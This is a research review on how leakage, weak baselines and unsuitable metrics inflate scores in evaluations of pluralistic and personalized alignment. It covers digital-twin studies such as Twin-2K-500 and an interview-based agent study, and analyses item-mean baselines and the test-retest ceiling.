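# Leakage and inflated results in evaluations of pluralistic and personalized alignment

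## What the evaluations claim and how leakage inflates them

Pluralistic alignment is a branch of AI research that aims to make a language model represent, adopt on request or reproduce people's differing views, instead of one averaged view. The related field of personalized alignment aims to fit a model's answers to one user's preferences. Researchers in both fields test their systems against records of what real people answered, rated or wrote, and many report that a model captures the values of a person, a group or a country. Some of the scores behind these claims are too high because of leakage, which happens when the model or the test draws on information that would not be available in the situation the claim is about.

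In an invented example, Maria answers forty survey questions. A researcher gives a language model thirty-nine of them with her answers and has it guess her answer to the remaining one, "Should petrol cost more so that people drive less?" The thirty-nine include "Would you accept higher fuel prices to reduce traffic?", which Maria answered no. The model correctly guesses that she is against, and the researcher writes that it predicts Maria's values. But the model only had to match two questions with the same meaning. This experiment can't show whether, without the similar question, the model would still have guessed right or done no better than it would for a stranger.

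### Three aims, and personalization

The usual division of pluralistic alignment into three aims comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024). A model meets the first aim, Overton pluralism, when its output contains every reasonable answer to a question $x$ and nothing else. This set of answers is the window $W(x)$, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large numbers of people would agree with it. Steerable pluralism means that, given a question and an attribute such as a culture, a political school or a value, the model produces a response that follows from that attribute. Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as the people in a reference group do.

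Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three aims to the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. To cover the range, a model should present every position with real support, which here means expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. To adopt a view, it might be told to put access for people with limited mobility first, and should then argue coherently from that priority. To match shares, it should choose the three positions in 50, 30 and 20 percent of its answers, if those are the shares among residents. In their review of the literature up to October 2026, they coded 38 tests from 29 papers that each compare a model with a defined human population on one of these aims. Four of the tests concern coverage, 16 concern steering and 18 concern matching shares.

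Leakage can enter the evaluation of each aim in a different way. Coverage, the fraction of people's views that appears in the model's output, is inflated if the researchers drew up the list of views with the help of the model they are testing. Steering looks faithful if the instruction already contains the answer, as in "reply as someone who opposes car-free streets". Matching looks impressive if the model's training text included the published poll percentages.

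Personalization has a different target. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward $r(x, y, u)$ for how well response $y$ to input $x$ satisfies user $u$, and seeks the behaviour that maximizes expected reward for each user separately. The formula does not include the population, and success at one task does not carry over to the other. Suppose 60 of 100 people oppose a measure and 40 support it. A model that predicts 60 opponents and 40 supporters matches the shares exactly, but if it labels all 40 real supporters as opponents, it is right about only 20 of the 100 people.

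Much of the work on individuals aims to imitate them rather than serve them. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one person's real responses. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes its task as answering new questions as that person would. Xie and colleagues exclude such simulation from personalized alignment because a system that mimics a user does not necessarily please that user. The difference matters less for the study of leakage, because both kinds of work test predictions about a person against that person's own record.

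### From data to evaluation

Seven data sources recur in this literature. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists two of them, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, as widely used tests of how well models match the share of people who hold each opinion.

- OpinionQA: Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), took 1,498 questions from 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center, with the answers of 60 demographic groups.
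- GlobalOpinionQA: Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, combined 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey, with answers by country.
- World Values Survey: 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories answered its seventh wave (2017–2022), according to the German data archive GESIS, in its *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*.
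- PRISM: Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people born in 75 countries describe themselves in a survey and then rate answers in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models.
- Community Alignment: Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers from people in five countries.
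- LaMP: Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, set seven tasks, such as predicting a star rating or writing an email subject line, in which the model sees what the same user wrote, tagged or rated before.
- Twin-2K-500: Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put 500 questions to 2,058 people in the United States over several weeks.

To turn such data into an evaluation, researchers choose the people, the items those people respond to (such as survey questions or pairs of chatbot answers), the profile, the score, and the baseline. The profile is everything the model receives about a person before it predicts their responses. The baseline is a simpler prediction that the model has to beat.

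Twin-2K-500 shows all five. Its people are the 2,058 participants who finished all four waves of the survey. The test items are 88 questions from replications of 16 known experiments on human judgment and from a study of purchase decisions. The profile consists of the remaining answers from the first three waves: demographics, personality scales, cognitive tests and economic games. Profiles of this kind are long. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which builds on the same dataset, each twin received answers to over 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. On a yes-or-no item a twin scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On a numerical item it scores

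$$1 - \frac{|a - \hat{a}|}{R},$$

where $a$ is the person's answer, $\hat{a}$ the prediction and $R$ the range of possible answers. The baseline is random guessing.

Toubia and colleagues also measured a ceiling for this score by having participants answer the 88 test questions again in the fourth wave. Their new answers scored 81.72 percent for agreement with their old ones. A model shouldn't be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with themselves, so researchers often divide a model's score by this test-retest figure. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that twins on this dataset score about 0.72 in absolute terms and 0.88 relative to the ceiling.

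The repeated wave also makes leakage easy to introduce. Toubia and colleagues note that later users of the data may pool all four waves when they build their twins. This is sensible if a twin will face entirely new questions, but if it is tested on the 88 repeated questions, its profile already contains the person's own answer to every one of them.

### Eight kinds of leakage

The fullest account of leakage comes from outside this field. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as "a spurious relationship between the independent variables and the target variable" that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared their data. The relationship is missing from the cases the scientific claim is about, so models usually perform worse there than they did in the test.

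Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 earlier reviews of errors in 17 scientific fields. Every review found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts cover only known cases and don't give an error rate. None of the fields is the study of how well language models represent people's values, so the counts show at most that careful researchers often make this mistake.

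For their own case study, they looked for papers that predict civil war with machine learning, and found 12 that tested on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, had incorrectly reused a dataset with values filled in. Kaufman and colleagues had included proxies for the outcome among the inputs. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's, the advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random case of war above a random case of peace.

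Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Four of them (L1.1 to L1.4) come from failing to separate training data from test data. Researchers may have no test set and report the score on the data the model learned from (L1.1). They may prepare the training and test data together (L1.2). For example, if they duplicate rare cases to balance a dataset before splitting it, copies of the same case end up in both parts. They may choose the model's inputs based on what works across the whole dataset, including the test data (L1.3). Or the dataset may contain duplicates from the start, and the split puts one copy in the training data and another in the test data (L1.4).

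L2 covers inputs that the model should not have. The standard example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from patients' use of blood-pressure drugs. A doctor seeing a new patient would not have that information, and would not need the prediction if they did.

In the remaining types of leakage, the test set differs from the situation in the claim. In temporal leakage (L3.1), a model that is supposed to forecast has been trained on data from after the test period. In non-independence (L3.2), training and test cases are related. For example, a study of tissue images had pictures of the same patients in both sets, although its claim was about new patients. In sampling bias (L3.3), researchers test on an unrepresentative sample, as in a study of autism diagnosis that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest. Earlier writers did not call sampling bias leakage,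 but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it has the same cause and the same effect on the score.

| Type | Counterpart in evaluations of values and preferences | Name for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| L1.1 No test set | Researchers adjust a prompt until it reproduces a set of survey answers, and report the score on those answers | Plain overfitting |
| L1.2 Joint preparation of training and test data | Researchers sort people into value types, or write summaries of them, from all their answers, and only then set the test answers aside | Depends on what the summary gives away |
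| L1.3 Choice of inputs on training and test data | Researchers pick the profile questions, or the rule that retrieves profile records, by its success on the test answers | Selection on similarity, where the rule favours records that resemble the test case |
| L1.4 Duplicates | The same question or text, or a paraphrase, stands in the training data and in the test | Train-test overlap |
| L2 Illegitimate inputs | The profile holds an answer that nearly gives away the one to predict | Target proxy |
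| L3.1 Temporal leakage | A model "forecasts" a survey that is older than its training text, or a user's later ratings help to predict earlier ones | Wrong order in time |
| L3.2 Non-independence | The same people, or questions from the same source survey, stand on both sides | Train-test overlap |
| L3.3 Sampling bias in the test | Researchers keep only the test cases that resemble the profile or the training data, and claim success for all cases | Selection on similarity |

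Only the first column comes from Kapoor and Narayanan. The counterparts extend their scheme by analogy, and the analogy fits some rows better than others. The names on the right do not match the scheme's categories one-to-one.

Train-test overlap can occur even when a question is new to the study, because the language model may have seen it in training on public text that outside researchers can seldom inspect. Several test items in Twin-2K-500 are decades-old classics from the literature on human judgment. Toubia and colleagues updated some details, for instance by replacing video rental stores with coffee shops in a problem about sunk costs, but the reworded items are still near copies. A model can have learned from the original publications how people typically respond to them. This is knowledge about the item rather than about any particular person, but it will raise the score on every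 person who responds in the typical way. To avoid this problem in one of LaMP's tasks, Salemi and colleagues used a private collection of emails that is unlikely to be in any model's training text.

Maria's question 17 could be classified under L2 or L1.4. It fits L2 because a profile entry is an input to the prediction. It also fits L1.4 because a profile entry pairs a question with an answer, just as a training example does, so its near copy in the test is a duplicate. L2 is the better place because removing duplicates between the training and test sets would not find question 17. Finding it requires comparing each test item with the profile that accompanies it.

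L1.3 is the loosest fit. In LaMP, a search program finds the user's past texts that are most relevant to the current input and adds them to the prompt. Selecting texts by similarity is not leakage in itself, since a real email assistant could also compare the new email with the old ones. It becomes leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense when researchers choose the search method by its success on the test answers, which Salemi and colleagues avoided by tuning on separate validation data. However, splitting the data does not settle how to interpret a gain. An old email may help because it resembles the new one, whoever wrote it, in which case the gain has little to do with the user.

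### What is fair depends on the claim

Kapoor and Narayanan count non-independence, where cases in the training and test sets are related, as leakage unless the claim concerns cases related in the same way. Similarly, they don't divide L2 into subtypes because whether an input is legitimate depends on the problem. We therefore can't call information leaked until we know what the score is meant to show. In evaluations of values and preferences, there are four main things a score might be meant to show.

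1. A known person on a new question. The system has this person's earlier answers and predicts a response to something that appears nowhere in the training data or the profile, not even as a near copy. Testing this takes an unseen-item split.
2. A new person on a known question. The training data hold other people's answers to the question but nothing from this person, whose profile arrives only at the moment of prediction. Testing this takes an unseen-person split.
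3. A new person on a new question. Both splits apply at once.
4. Transfer to another construct, survey or time. A construct is the underlying attitude or trait that several questions measure, such as trust in institutions. Here the system has to carry what it learned about trust over to, say, attitudes to risk, or from one survey organization's questions to another's, or from 2018 to 2026.

The claims are listed from weakest to strongest, though the order of the first two is partly a convention, because which is harder depends on whether people differ more than questions do. A claim about both new people and new questions is stronger than either, and a claim of transfer is stronger still.

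Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about groups, arguing that holding out questions tests a different capability from holding out groups, combinations of attributes or later periods. Existing designs often don't match any one of these four exactly. LaMP has two splits. One divides each user's record by date, so it tests later items from known users. The other puts different users in the training and test data, but each test user still has a profile, so these users are new to the training but not unknown. Because this second split separates users rather than items, it doesn't prevent the same film from appearing in both the training and test data of the film-tagging task. Twin-2K-500 tests predictions about known people. Its profiles contain personality scales and economic games, while its test consists of judgment experiments and purchases, so it also partly tests generalization to another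 construct.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 respondents oppose higher petrol prices, and that a model has trained on their answers. It predicts opposition for everybody, including Maria, and is right 80 percent of the time. A polling firm that has interviewed 2,000 people can legitimately use this model to predict a new person's answer, because it already has other people's answers to the same question. But suppose a city council wants to predict how residents would respond to a proposal that nobody has been asked about. It has no earlier answers for the model to learn from. If the council takes the same 80 percent, from the same model and data, as a forecast of how well the model will do on the proposal, it is relying on leakage.

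Question 17 is harder to defend. A firm filling gaps in a long questionnaire could fairly use one answer to predict the answer to a nearly identical question. But the prediction is then trivial, as with the blood-pressure drugs, and a high score shows that the questionnaire has redundant questions.

Claims of transfer deserve particular suspicion, because surveys with different names share questions. About one in seven of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA comes from the World Values Survey, so testing a model on one after training it on the other is not a fully independent test. Wu and Bodhwani warn of this hidden overlap between benchmarks. The World Values Survey also shares a common core of questions with the European Values Study, and GESIS lists ten countries that took part in both during the same round. A model trained on the European data and tested on the world data therefore gets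 the same core questions again, with answers mostly from the same years. An eighth wave of the World Values Survey started in January 2024 and was to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page. Answers from that wave should make a better test of transfer over time, at least for models whose training text ends before the results came out.

### Inflation without leakage

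The polling firm's 80 percent result involves no leakage, but it doesn't show that the model captures anything specific to Maria. The firm still needs a sensible baseline. The result looks like insight into individuals when the firm compares the model with random guessing, but the model does no better than a rule that gives everyone the average human answer (the item-mean baseline).

Unsuitable metrics also produce high scores. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, random guessing gets an average Twin-2K-500 score of 0.60. A program that always answers 3 gets 0.70, beating the random baseline without any information about anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan give a cruder example, in which a model reaches high accuracy by always predicting the class that nearly all cases fall in. They list the choice of metric and poor data as problems separate from leakage.

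Preference data can also make a model look better than it is when raters never see answers that reflect different values. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models everyday requests and collected sets of four answers from each. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of the four expressed traditional values or what the World Values Survey literature calls survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security. Yet many people in all five countries preferred such answers when the researchers offered them. If raters only see four variants of one outlook, they will choose by length or tone, and a model that treats everybody alike can appear to serve everybody well. Evaluators would have to change the answers on offer to find out whether it does.

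Small test samples can also make results unreliable. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined a civil-war model by Blair and Sambanis whose test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's reported score was 0.85, with a 95 percent interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and its lead over simpler models was not statistically significant. Tests on a small demographic group or a few dozen users can be unreliable for the same reason.

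These faults need different repairs. Removing leaked information lowers the model's score. A stronger baseline narrows the model's lead without changing its score, and a different metric changes both scores. When a study has several faults, the leak should be removed first. Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage had affected the old logistic regressions as well as the complex models, so running a baseline on the same leaky data does not correct for the leak. In their cases, the complex models tended to exploit the spurious patterns more easily, which accounted for part of their apparent lead. There is reason to expect the same when a language model is compared with a simple statistical rule, because the language model can recognize a paraphrase without any training on the survey.

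## Repeated surveys of the same people: what a high accuracy score contains

The Twin-2K-500 digital twins match their human counterparts' answers with about 72 percent accuracy, compared with about 82 percent for people who retake the survey. An accuracy score combines knowledge of how people in general answer a question with knowledge of how one person differs from them, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a twin closely copies its counterpart. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated the two kinds of knowledge in four public datasets and found that much of the accuracy comes from the general kind.

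### Splitting an answer

Ahn and colleagues first put every answer on a scale from 0 to 100, so that five-point and seven-point questions count alike. They then write person $p$'s answer to question $i$ as

$$z_{pi} = \bar{z}_i + d_{pi},$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ is the item mean (the average human answer to that question) and $d_{pi}$ is the person's deviation from it. Part of the deviation returns when the person answers again, and part of it doesn't:

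$$d_{pi} = s_{pi} + e_{pi}.$$

Here $s$ is stable signal and $e$ is noise. A single survey records only their sum, so this step needs people who answered the same questions twice. The stable signal then splits once more:

$$s_{pi} = \theta_p + \gamma_{pi}.$$

The general tendency $\theta_p$ is how much higher or lower person $p$ tends to answer than other people, and it is the same on every question. The question-specific part $\gamma_{pi}$ is the stable difference that remains on question $i$.

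Suppose Maria rates her support for higher petrol prices at 25, a deviation of −15 from the average of 40. She answers about 5 points below other people on most questions and is consistently another 8 points below them on petrol. The last 2 points reflect the day she took the survey, so 40 − 5 − 8 − 2 = 25. A system given only the average for this question would predict 40, while one also given everything stable about Maria would predict 27 and could reach 25 only by chance.

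To score a model on the deviations alone, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from the model's prediction as well, $\hat{d}_{pi} = \hat{z}_{pi} - \bar{z}_i$, and compute the squared correlation over all pairs of people and questions:

$$R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \mathrm{Corr}(d_{pi}, \hat{d}_{pi})^2.$$

A program that predicts the item mean for everybody has $\hat{d} = 0$ throughout and earns nothing.

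The repeated wave of Twin-2K-500 shows how high this score could go. It contains 49 suitable questions that the same people answered twice, a median of about four weeks apart. In these data the general tendency accounts for 6.4 percent of the variance in deviations, the question-specific part for 54.8 percent and noise for 38.8 percent. A perfect predictor would know $s$ but not $e$, and its de-meaned R² would be

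$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(e)} = 61.2\%.$$

This is the test-retest ceiling. The same ratio is the correlation between a person's two answers after subtracting the item means, because the answers share $s$ but have separate noise. A repeated survey can therefore measure it.

These shares show that people differ mostly in how they respond to particular questions, and only to a small degree in a general tendency to answer high or low. A profile that describes a person in broad terms gives little information about their responses to particular questions.

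### What the average answer scores by itself

Most accuracy measures in this literature average how close predictions are to answers, which on the common scale is $100 - |z_{pi} - \hat{z}_{pi}|$. If a program predicts the question's mean for everyone, its error on each answer is the distance between that answer and the mean. So if answers lie on average 15 points from the mean, the program scores 85 without using any information about individuals.

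Dividing the program's score by people's own consistency makes the program look even better. Suppose that people's repeated answers differ by 10 points on average, so they score 90 against their own earlier answers. The program's score of 85 then becomes 85/90, or 94 percent of human consistency. But both scores include credit for the item mean, and dividing one by the other does not remove it.

Researchers have rarely checked for this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models in place of human respondents. Of these, 35 compared only averages, 11 also compared the distribution of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. None of the 6 reported the item-mean baseline. The review doesn't cover the whole field, it uses a narrow definition of a test of individuals, and one of the 6 papers predicts physiological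 measurements instead of opinions. But it includes the two best-known studies of this kind, Twin-2K-500 and the interview-based agents behind the "85 percent" figure, discussed below.

For their own comparison, Ahn and colleagues used predictions from earlier studies. The four datasets are Twin-2K-500; political attitudes from the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES); SocSci210, a collection of 210 social-science experiments; and the mega-study reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, which ran 19 new studies on both digital twins and people. For SocSci210, they ran a published model, Socrates, on 40 experiments outside its training data. They computed the item-mean baseline for each person from other participants only, so the person's own answer never entered the prediction.

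| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1, full profile | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The datasets use different accuracy measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The baseline leads in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On Twin-2K-500 the model reaches 89.0 percent of the retest score, which is less impressive than it sounds because the item mean reaches 92.6 percent.

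The twins' scores look impressive because typical answers earn credit under the metric and because the scores are usually compared with random guessing. This inflation isn't leakage in the strict sense, since the twins received nothing that they would lack in real use.

The baseline does have an advantage over the twins, because it uses other people's answers to the question being predicted. A question that nobody has yet answered has no item mean, so a model that comes within three points of the baseline's accuracy is useful there. One of the six papers, by Jia and colleagues, left out majority-answer baselines for this reason. The reason applies to claims about new questions, for which a fairer baseline is the same model with an empty profile. Ahn and colleagues report that full profiles improved accuracy only slightly over empty ones in the mega-study. The item mean is still a fair baseline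 for claims about a new person answering a known question, and the model should beat it. De-meaned R² avoids the dispute because it uses the human averages only for scoring and doesn't give them to any of the methods being compared.

Predicting averages is also useful in itself. A researcher who is choosing between draft questions, or wants a rough idea of where a population stands, doesn't need to know what any particular person thinks. Across 133 questions in the mega-study, the twins' average answers correlated at 0.77 with the human averages and were off by 8.6 points on average. That is good enough to rank questions but poor for estimating a poll result. The results are more worrying for a researcher studying disagreement. On the median question, the spread of the twins' answers was only 63 percent of the human spread in the mega-study, 58 percent in Twin-2K-500 and 49 percent in SocSci210.

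### How much of the person gets through

The personal signal is small but real. Ahn and colleagues ran a shuffled-person control on the mega-study, scoring each twin's predictions against a different participant in the same study. In 10,000 reshuffles, the de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036 percent, compared with 4.44 percent for the correct pairing. If the twins had captured only what is typical, shuffling would have made no difference.

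Squaring a correlation makes a weak one look weaker. The 5.28 percent on Twin-2K-500 and the ceiling of 61.2 percent correspond to correlations of 0.23 and 0.78. The twins thus reach about 9 percent of the ceiling when the correlations are squared and a little under 30 percent when they are not. Neither figure supports calling the twins near copies. The mega-study itself reports a similar correlation between twins and people, averaging about 0.20 when computed separately for each of 164 outcomes.

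This explains how two studies of the same twins could reach opposite conclusions. Toubia and colleagues measured accuracy, and predictions near the average score well on that measure. The mega-study measured whether people who scored high on a question had twins who also scored high, and knowing the average does not help with that.

The loss is concentrated in the question-specific part. On Twin-2K-500, the model recovers about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of their question-specific signal. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovers 58 percent of that signal, so most of what the model misses is recoverable. Recovery also varies with the topic. On ten questions about participants' own support for various policies, the question-specific part of the model's predictions accounts for 13.4 percent of the variance in deviations. On 29 items outside that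 task, it accounts for 0.4 percent, although people's answers are nearly as stable there. Profiles may contain more information relevant to policy than to the other tasks. If so, the better result also raises the question of how close a profile entry can come to the answer before it becomes a target proxy.

Either the profiles lack the needed information or the model fails to use it. To find out how much the profiles contain, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a standard linear method that guards against overfitting. For each question, they fitted the regression to some participants' profiles and answers, then used it to predict the deviations of others. Its de-meaned R² was 15.4 percent on Twin-2K-500 and 9.0 percent on the mega-study, compared with 5.3 and 4.4 percent for the language models. Ahn and colleagues present the regression only as a reference, because it had other people's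 answers to learn from. Still, its results show that the profiles hold two to three times as much personal information as the models extracted. Both regression scores are also well below 61.2 percent, so a good part of the stable signal is probably missing from the profiles, or at least can't be extracted by a linear method.

Longer profiles help only a little. In the mega-study, de-meaned R² rose from 0.10 percent with an empty profile to 2.19 percent with demographics and 4.44 percent with a participant's entire record. Changing the model or the instructions didn't raise R² further. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models scored between 2.19 and 3.44 percent.

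### Wider answers are not better ones

Twins give answers that vary too little, but fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on real human answers, can widen the spread. In the mega-study, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions on the median question from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread.

At the same time, the question-specific personal signal in the predictions fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percent of the variance in deviations. It fell further, from 5.67 to 0.52 percent, for a fine-tuned model that Toubia and colleagues released for Twin-2K-500. In the mega-study, the correlation between predicted and human averages also fell, from 0.77 to 0.59.

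Adding a random number to each prediction can make the answers vary as widely as people's do, but it makes the predictions for each person less accurate. An evaluation that checks only whether the distribution looks human would count this as an improvement. The two cases don't prove that fine-tuning must fail, however. Toubia and colleagues tuned their model only lightly, on 500 profiles, and the mega-study's researchers noted that their model followed instructions less well after tuning.

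SocSci210 also shows how leakage in the strict sense could have produced a false success. Socrates's developers fine-tuned the model on 170 of the 210 experiments and held out the other 40. Ahn and colleagues scored one version of it on both sets. Its de-meaned R² was 7.57 percent on the training experiments and 0.73 percent on the held-out ones. GPT-4o-mini, which was not fine-tuned on these experiments, scored 1.50 and 1.77 percent on the same two sets. Testing Socrates only on its training experiments would have made its personal signal look about ten times as large as it is on new ones. The developers avoided this mistake by holding out entire studies. The item-mean problem would remain even with a perfect split, as the results for the 40 held-out experiments in the table show.

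### Interviews and the 85 percent figure

The best-known accuracy score in this literature comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life stories, work, health, money and political views, following a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project. Each participant's agent was a language model with the full interview transcript in its prompt and an instruction to imitate that person.

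The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of backgrounds, behaviour and attitudes. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the participant's chosen option. Two weeks later the participants answered again. The agents were right 68.85 percent of the time, and people matched their own first answers 81.25 percent of the time, so

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85.$$

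The 85 percent score means that the agents matched people's answers 85 percent as often as people matched their own when surveyed again. Agents that knew only age, race, gender and political ideology reached 71 percent on the same measure, and agents that had a short self-description reached 70. The interview therefore added about 14 points. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study that simulates how adults would judge Canada's AI strategy, cites the 85 percent without that context as evidence that agents can draw on real individuals' data.

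Park and colleagues also tested which aspects of the interviews made the agents accurate. When they deleted a random 80 percent of the transcript, the normalized score fell only to 79 percent. When they replaced the transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking, it fell to 83 percent, so style matters little. In a sample of 100 participants, agents given survey answers, personality scales and game results instead of an interview reached 76 percent. To guard against near-duplicates, these agents were not given any entries from the same category as the question to be predicted. The interview agents had no such safeguard, so part of their lead could reflect closer access to the answers.

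The 2024 paper described the overlap between the interview and the survey as thematic and said that the interview did not include specific survey questions. In a late-2026 revision under a new title, Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions, first with a language model and then by hand, and found 27 survey questions that also appeared in the interview in the same or nearly the same words. Most concerned facts such as education, marital status or whether one's mother had worked, but they also included party identification and religion.

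This is leakage in the strict sense, but it accounts for only a small part of the score. In the revision, which uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, the agents are right 72.4 percent of the time on all 177 questions and 69.4 percent on the 150 that remain without the duplicates. People also repeat their own answers less consistently on the remaining questions, at 79.5 percent, so the score normalized by that consistency falls less, from about 89 to about 87 percent.

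Removing duplicate questions doesn't remove answers that people volunteered. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and judge whether they revealed the answers to the remaining questions. The transcripts stated the answer to 10.5 percent of them, and stated or implied it for 41.4 percent. For instance, a participant who had been on disability for 17 years had in effect already answered whether they had a supervisor at work. An agent can fairly use such remarks to fill in a questionnaire from an interview, but they aren't evidence that it worked out a person's unspoken attitudes.

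The distinction between looking up an answer and inferring it matters particularly for values. In their interviews, participants had stated 32 percent of the answers about facts and behaviour, but only 2 percent of those about political attitudes and votes and 1 percent of those about social and moral attitudes. Interview agents had their largest advantage over survey-based agents when the answer was in the transcript. But they weren't only looking answers up, because they still beat the demographic agents by 5 points on questions whose answers were neither stated nor clearly implied in the transcript. The interviews brought no improvement in the economic games, in which people divide real money. These games are a harder test because no participant had said how they would play.

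The revision also adds a baseline that the original lacked. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question is right 59.3 percent of the time. Demographic agents score 60.4 percent, and agents based on self-descriptions score 59.7 percent. The 2024 comparison between types of agent was therefore largely a comparison with agents that barely beat this baseline. Interview agents score 69.4 percent, about halfway from the baseline to people's own consistency. Agents that also have the person's other survey answers score 72.8 percent, about two thirds of the way.

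The result for Park and colleagues' interview agents is far better than the tenth of the question-specific signal that Ahn and colleagues found, and it is evidence against the claim that language models can only predict averages. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Park and colleagues count exact matches, and their questions include many facts about a person's life that come up naturally in an interview. The questions in Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study are mostly about judgments and reactions that the profile doesn't cover. A de-meaned score for the interview agents, calculated separately for facts and attitudes, would show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the questions.

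Park and colleagues usually scored agents against participants' answers from the first round, which also supplied the profiles. The revision also reports scores against answers given two weeks later. On those, agents built from survey answers fell from 69.3 to 67.7 percent and interview agents from 69.4 to 68.5, while demographic agents' scores did not change. A likely reason is that answers from one sitting share the mood and habits of that day. If so, a little of the agents' accuracy came from information about the day rather than the person. The ceiling that Ahn and colleagues calculate assumes that a prediction is independent of such noise, so it is safest to use when the profile and the test come from different days.

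### Newer models and other surveys

Zhang and Ma (2026) found the same gap between accuracy and knowledge of individuals in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They rebuilt the Twin-2K-500 twins with six language models, and accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent. They also checked, for each question, whether the twins ranked in the same order as the people. Most correlations were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

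Zhang and Ma also computed correlations across each person's answers to different questions. These profile correlations were medium to large, which is easy to misread as evidence of a good individual match. Almost everybody agrees more with some statements than with others, so a list of item means will correlate with nearly anyone's answers. Ahn and colleagues tested this on the mega-study, where the twins' predictions correlated with a person's answers at 0.35 on average and the item means at 0.42.

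Correcting the twins' answers afterwards can also bring them closer to the human answers as a group without ordering individuals more accurately. In a test with personality questions, Zhang and Ma corrected the average answer to each item. The twins' average trait scores then matched the human ones, but the ordering of individuals hardly changed. When they instead made the twins' answers follow the human distribution, the ordering got worse, much as it did in the fine-tuned models.

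They also asked whether a twin's personality score measures the same thing as a human one. For this, psychologists require metric invariance, which means that each item is tied equally strongly to its trait in both groups. If "worries a lot" tracks other signs of anxiety more closely among twins than among people, equal scores don't mean equal anxiety. No comparison between twins and humans met the condition, and more than half of the items differed. The ties were often stronger among twins, which suggests that their personalities are more consistent than real ones. Even highly accurate twins of this kind would mislead a researcher studying how traits relate to each other.

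Models may have read about the classic judgment experiments in Twin-2K-500 during training, but that knowledge can lower a twin's score when it leads to the right answer on a question people tend to get wrong. One experiment gives people an arbitrary number and then asks how many African countries there are, to see whether the number pulls their guesses toward it. Qwen 2.5 Max answered 54, the correct figure, in 99.95 percent of cases and showed almost no pull. Of the 16 effects that appeared in the human data, the six models reproduced between 5 and 11.

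In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of a written answer. The profiles came from 100 Lithuanian employees and listed eleven facts, such as age, education, position and the size of the organization. The survey had 68 questions about work and change at work. They treated each set of probabilities as a forecast and scored it against the person's real answer, with a larger penalty the further the probability lay from that answer. As a baseline, they used the answer frequencies of 163 other employees as the forecast for everyone.

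All 14 models forecast worse than those frequencies, by 6 to 55 percent. Most of the gap arose because the models misjudged employees in general, on whom only the baseline had real data. After Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė blended each forecast with the frequencies, the results ranged from 0.5 percent worse to 0.9 percent better than the baseline. But there was little room for improvement in this survey. A regression that learned from the other employees how the eleven facts relate to answers improved on the frequencies by only 1.0 percent.

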